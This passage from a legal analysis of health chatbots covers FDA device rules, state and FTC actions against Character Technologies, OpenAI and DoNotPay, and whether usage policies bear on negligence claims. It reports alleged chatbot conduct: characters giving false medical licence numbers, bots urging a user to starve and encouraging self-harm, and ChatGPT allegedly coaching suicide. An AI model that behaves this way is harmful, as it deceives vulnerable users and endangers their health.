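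The FDA considers some device functions between these categories low-risk and doesn't intend to regulate them actively. One example is software that gives people with a diagnosed psychiatric condition a daily coping technique. A chatbot that responds freely to someone's symptoms is harder to fit into this group, because nobody can check all its replies in advance. The separate exemption for software that supports clinicians doesn't apply to Maya, which talks to patients.

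Device law and Anthropic's policy can therefore classify the same app differently. If Maya's website promises only relaxation but the model tells one subscriber to halve her antidepressant dose, Anthropic counts that reply as medical advice. The FDA would ask whether the company intended the app to give such advice, and repeated replies like this would be evidence that it did.

### Public action against chatbots

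Public authorities have mostly acted against companies that run general or role-play chatbots, rather than dedicated therapy apps. Pennsylvania's case against Character Technologies over its "doctor of psychiatry" character is the closest to a licensing case. Holland & Knight's *The AI Doctor Will See You Now* (2026) describes it as a first-of-its-kind action by a state medical board. The case was still pending when the company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. Bankruptcy normally pauses lawsuits, but US law exempts governments enforcing their regulatory powers. Pennsylvania may therefore still be able to seek an order against the company, though collecting money would be harder.

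The problem doesn't seem limited to one company. White (2026) reports in *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI, multiple chatbots continue to pose* that a journalist at the news organisation Spotlight PA tried 10 popular companion chatbots. On five of them, including Replika and Nomi.AI, a character gave a false Pennsylvania medical licence number when asked. The journalist had chosen or created doctor characters, so the test doesn't show how often ordinary users meet such claims.

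In its suit against Character Technologies, Kentucky alleges that one chatbot told a user to "starve yourself for a week or two" and that another encouraged someone who was considering cutting themselves, according to NDTV's *Character.AI Chatbots Called Users "Ugly", Encouraged Them To "Starve"*. How these conversations came about is unclear.

On 14 October 2026, several states filed separate suits against OpenAI under their consumer-protection laws. KSAT's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026) counts at least eight. Iowa alleges that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice and coaches people to commit suicide. Arizona alleges that OpenAI did not disclose harms to minors, including harms from medical guidance, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Arizona sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety concerns and consumer fraud*. OpenAI says it has built protections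 for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them. The suits concern OpenAI's own product, so their outcome doesn't depend on its rules for deployers.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer-protection law, ordered seven companies in September 2025 to provide information about companion chatbots and their effects on children. It was conducting a study and didn't accuse the companies of breaking the law. The FTC's closest precedent on claims of expertise is its case against DoNotPay, which sold what it called a robot lawyer. The FTC alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer, and the company settled for $193,000. The same reasoning could apply to an untested chatbot advertised as having a psychologist's skill.

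| Authority and target | Allegation or subject | Stage | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania, Character Technologies | Unlawful practice of medicine | Suit filed May 2026; company bankrupt in October | No known finding |
| Kentucky, Character Technologies | Chatbots encouraged self-harm and endangered children | Suit filed January 2026; full complaint public in October | No known finding |
| At least eight states, OpenAI | Harm to children and deception of adults, including through medical advice | Suits filed October 2026 | No known finding |
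| Texas, Meta and Character.AI | Deceptive marketing as mental-health tools | Investigation announced August 2025 | No known finding |
| FTC, seven companies | Effects of companion chatbots on children | Information orders issued September 2025 | Study, with no accusation |
| FTC, DoNotPay | Untested claims about a "robot lawyer" | Final order in 2025 | Settlement of $193,000 |

Private lawsuits have produced more settlements than rulings. In January 2026, families settled five suits over teenagers' suicides and mental health crises that they blamed partly on chatbots, according to Holland & Knight. A settlement doesn't establish that the allegations were true. Another suit claims that ChatGPT broke California law by giving a man unlicensed medical advice that led to a mental health crisis, according to CBS News. That suit could test whether licensing law applies to a developer whose model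 gives advice directly.

### Is a usage policy evidence of reasonable care?

A subscriber injured by Maya's unreviewed advice may sue the company behind the app for negligence, but would have to show that it failed to take reasonable care. Anthropic's review requirement could help the subscriber's case because it shows that the app company knew of the risk and had agreed to a practical precaution. If other developers adopted similar rules, the subscriber could also argue that review had become normal practice in the industry.

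The company could answer that a private contract doesn't define what is legally reasonable. A business might breach Anthropic's policy by doing something OpenAI's would allow. A developer may also write a strict rule to protect itself. If courts treated every such rule as the legal minimum, businesses would have a reason to write weaker ones.

No court appears to have decided how much weight an AI developer's usage policy should have in such a case, but *Wal-Mart Stores v. Wright* (2002) gives reason for caution. A customer who had slipped in a shop relied on Walmart's own safety manual. The Indiana Supreme Court ordered a new trial because the judge had told jurors that the manual could show what Walmart considered ordinary care. The court reasoned that a company may set itself a higher standard than the law requires. Other courts may let a jury hear about a company's own rules, but those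 rules don't normally settle what reasonable care is.

The subscriber's case may be stronger if the company also broke a law meant to protect people's safety. In Illinois, such a breach can itself be evidence of negligence, though the company may try to show that it acted reasonably. The state's therapy law would therefore probably help her more than Anthropic's policy, if she could show that the breach caused her injury.

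The plaintiffs in the settled chatbot suits pointed to missing precautions, including clinical escalation protocols and parental notification. OpenAI suggests escalation paths in its guidance on products for minors, so a future plaintiff could cite that guidance to show the precaution was known and feasible. But the settlements left open whether the law required such a precaution. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed most of the claims to proceed in one of the cases, over the death of 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III, but it settled before a trial could decide whether Character.AI had taken reasonable care.

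In Utah, a chatbot supplier that keeps a written policy meeting the state's requirements can use it as an affirmative defence, which the supplier has to prove, according to ETO AGORA's *Utah HB 452 (Artificial Intelligence Amendments 2025)* (2025). Accepting Anthropic's policy might not be enough, because the supplier needs a policy for its own chatbot.

Developers can also cite their policies to defend themselves in lawsuits. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after talking to ChatGPT, sued OpenAI. OpenAI argued in its response that he had broken its terms, which forbid using the service for self-harm and require minors to have a parent's permission. A jury might accept this defence in part, or might conclude that a developer who bans such use can foresee it and should guard against it.

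Anthropic's clause making the reviewer responsible raises a similar issue, because a company could argue that its clinician should have caught the model's mistake and therefore caused the harm. California's AB 2575 would have stopped companies that develop or deploy clinical AI from arguing that a professional's failure to override it relieved them of responsibility. The governor vetoed the bill, so companies can still try that argument.

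### Can end users enforce the policy?

A subscriber could try to enforce Anthropic's policy directly by arguing that Anthropic's contract with the deployer was meant to benefit her. Anthropic's statement that its high-risk requirements are "meant to protect individuals" supports this argument. But California's Supreme Court set a demanding test in *Goonewardene v. ADP* (2019). An outsider must show that she would benefit from the contract, that benefiting her was a motivating purpose of the parties, and that letting her sue fits their objectives and reasonable expectations. The court decided that an employee couldn't enforce her employer's contract with its payroll company, even though the contract concerned her pay.

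A subscriber who sued the developer for failing to enforce its policy would face another obstacle. In *Doe v. Wal-Mart Stores* (2009), workers at foreign factories relied on labour standards in Walmart's contracts with its suppliers. A federal appeals court rejected their claims because Walmart had reserved the right to inspect the factories but hadn't promised the workers that it would. Anthropic and OpenAI similarly reserve the right to suspend deployers, which isn't a promise to each subscriber that they will do so.

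A user would be in a stronger position if the deployer made the promise to her directly. If Maya's website said that a clinician reviews all medication advice, but none did, she could rely on that statement under contract or consumer-protection law without enforcing Anthropic's policy. California's SB 243 also lets users sue if a breach of its companion-chatbot rules injures them.
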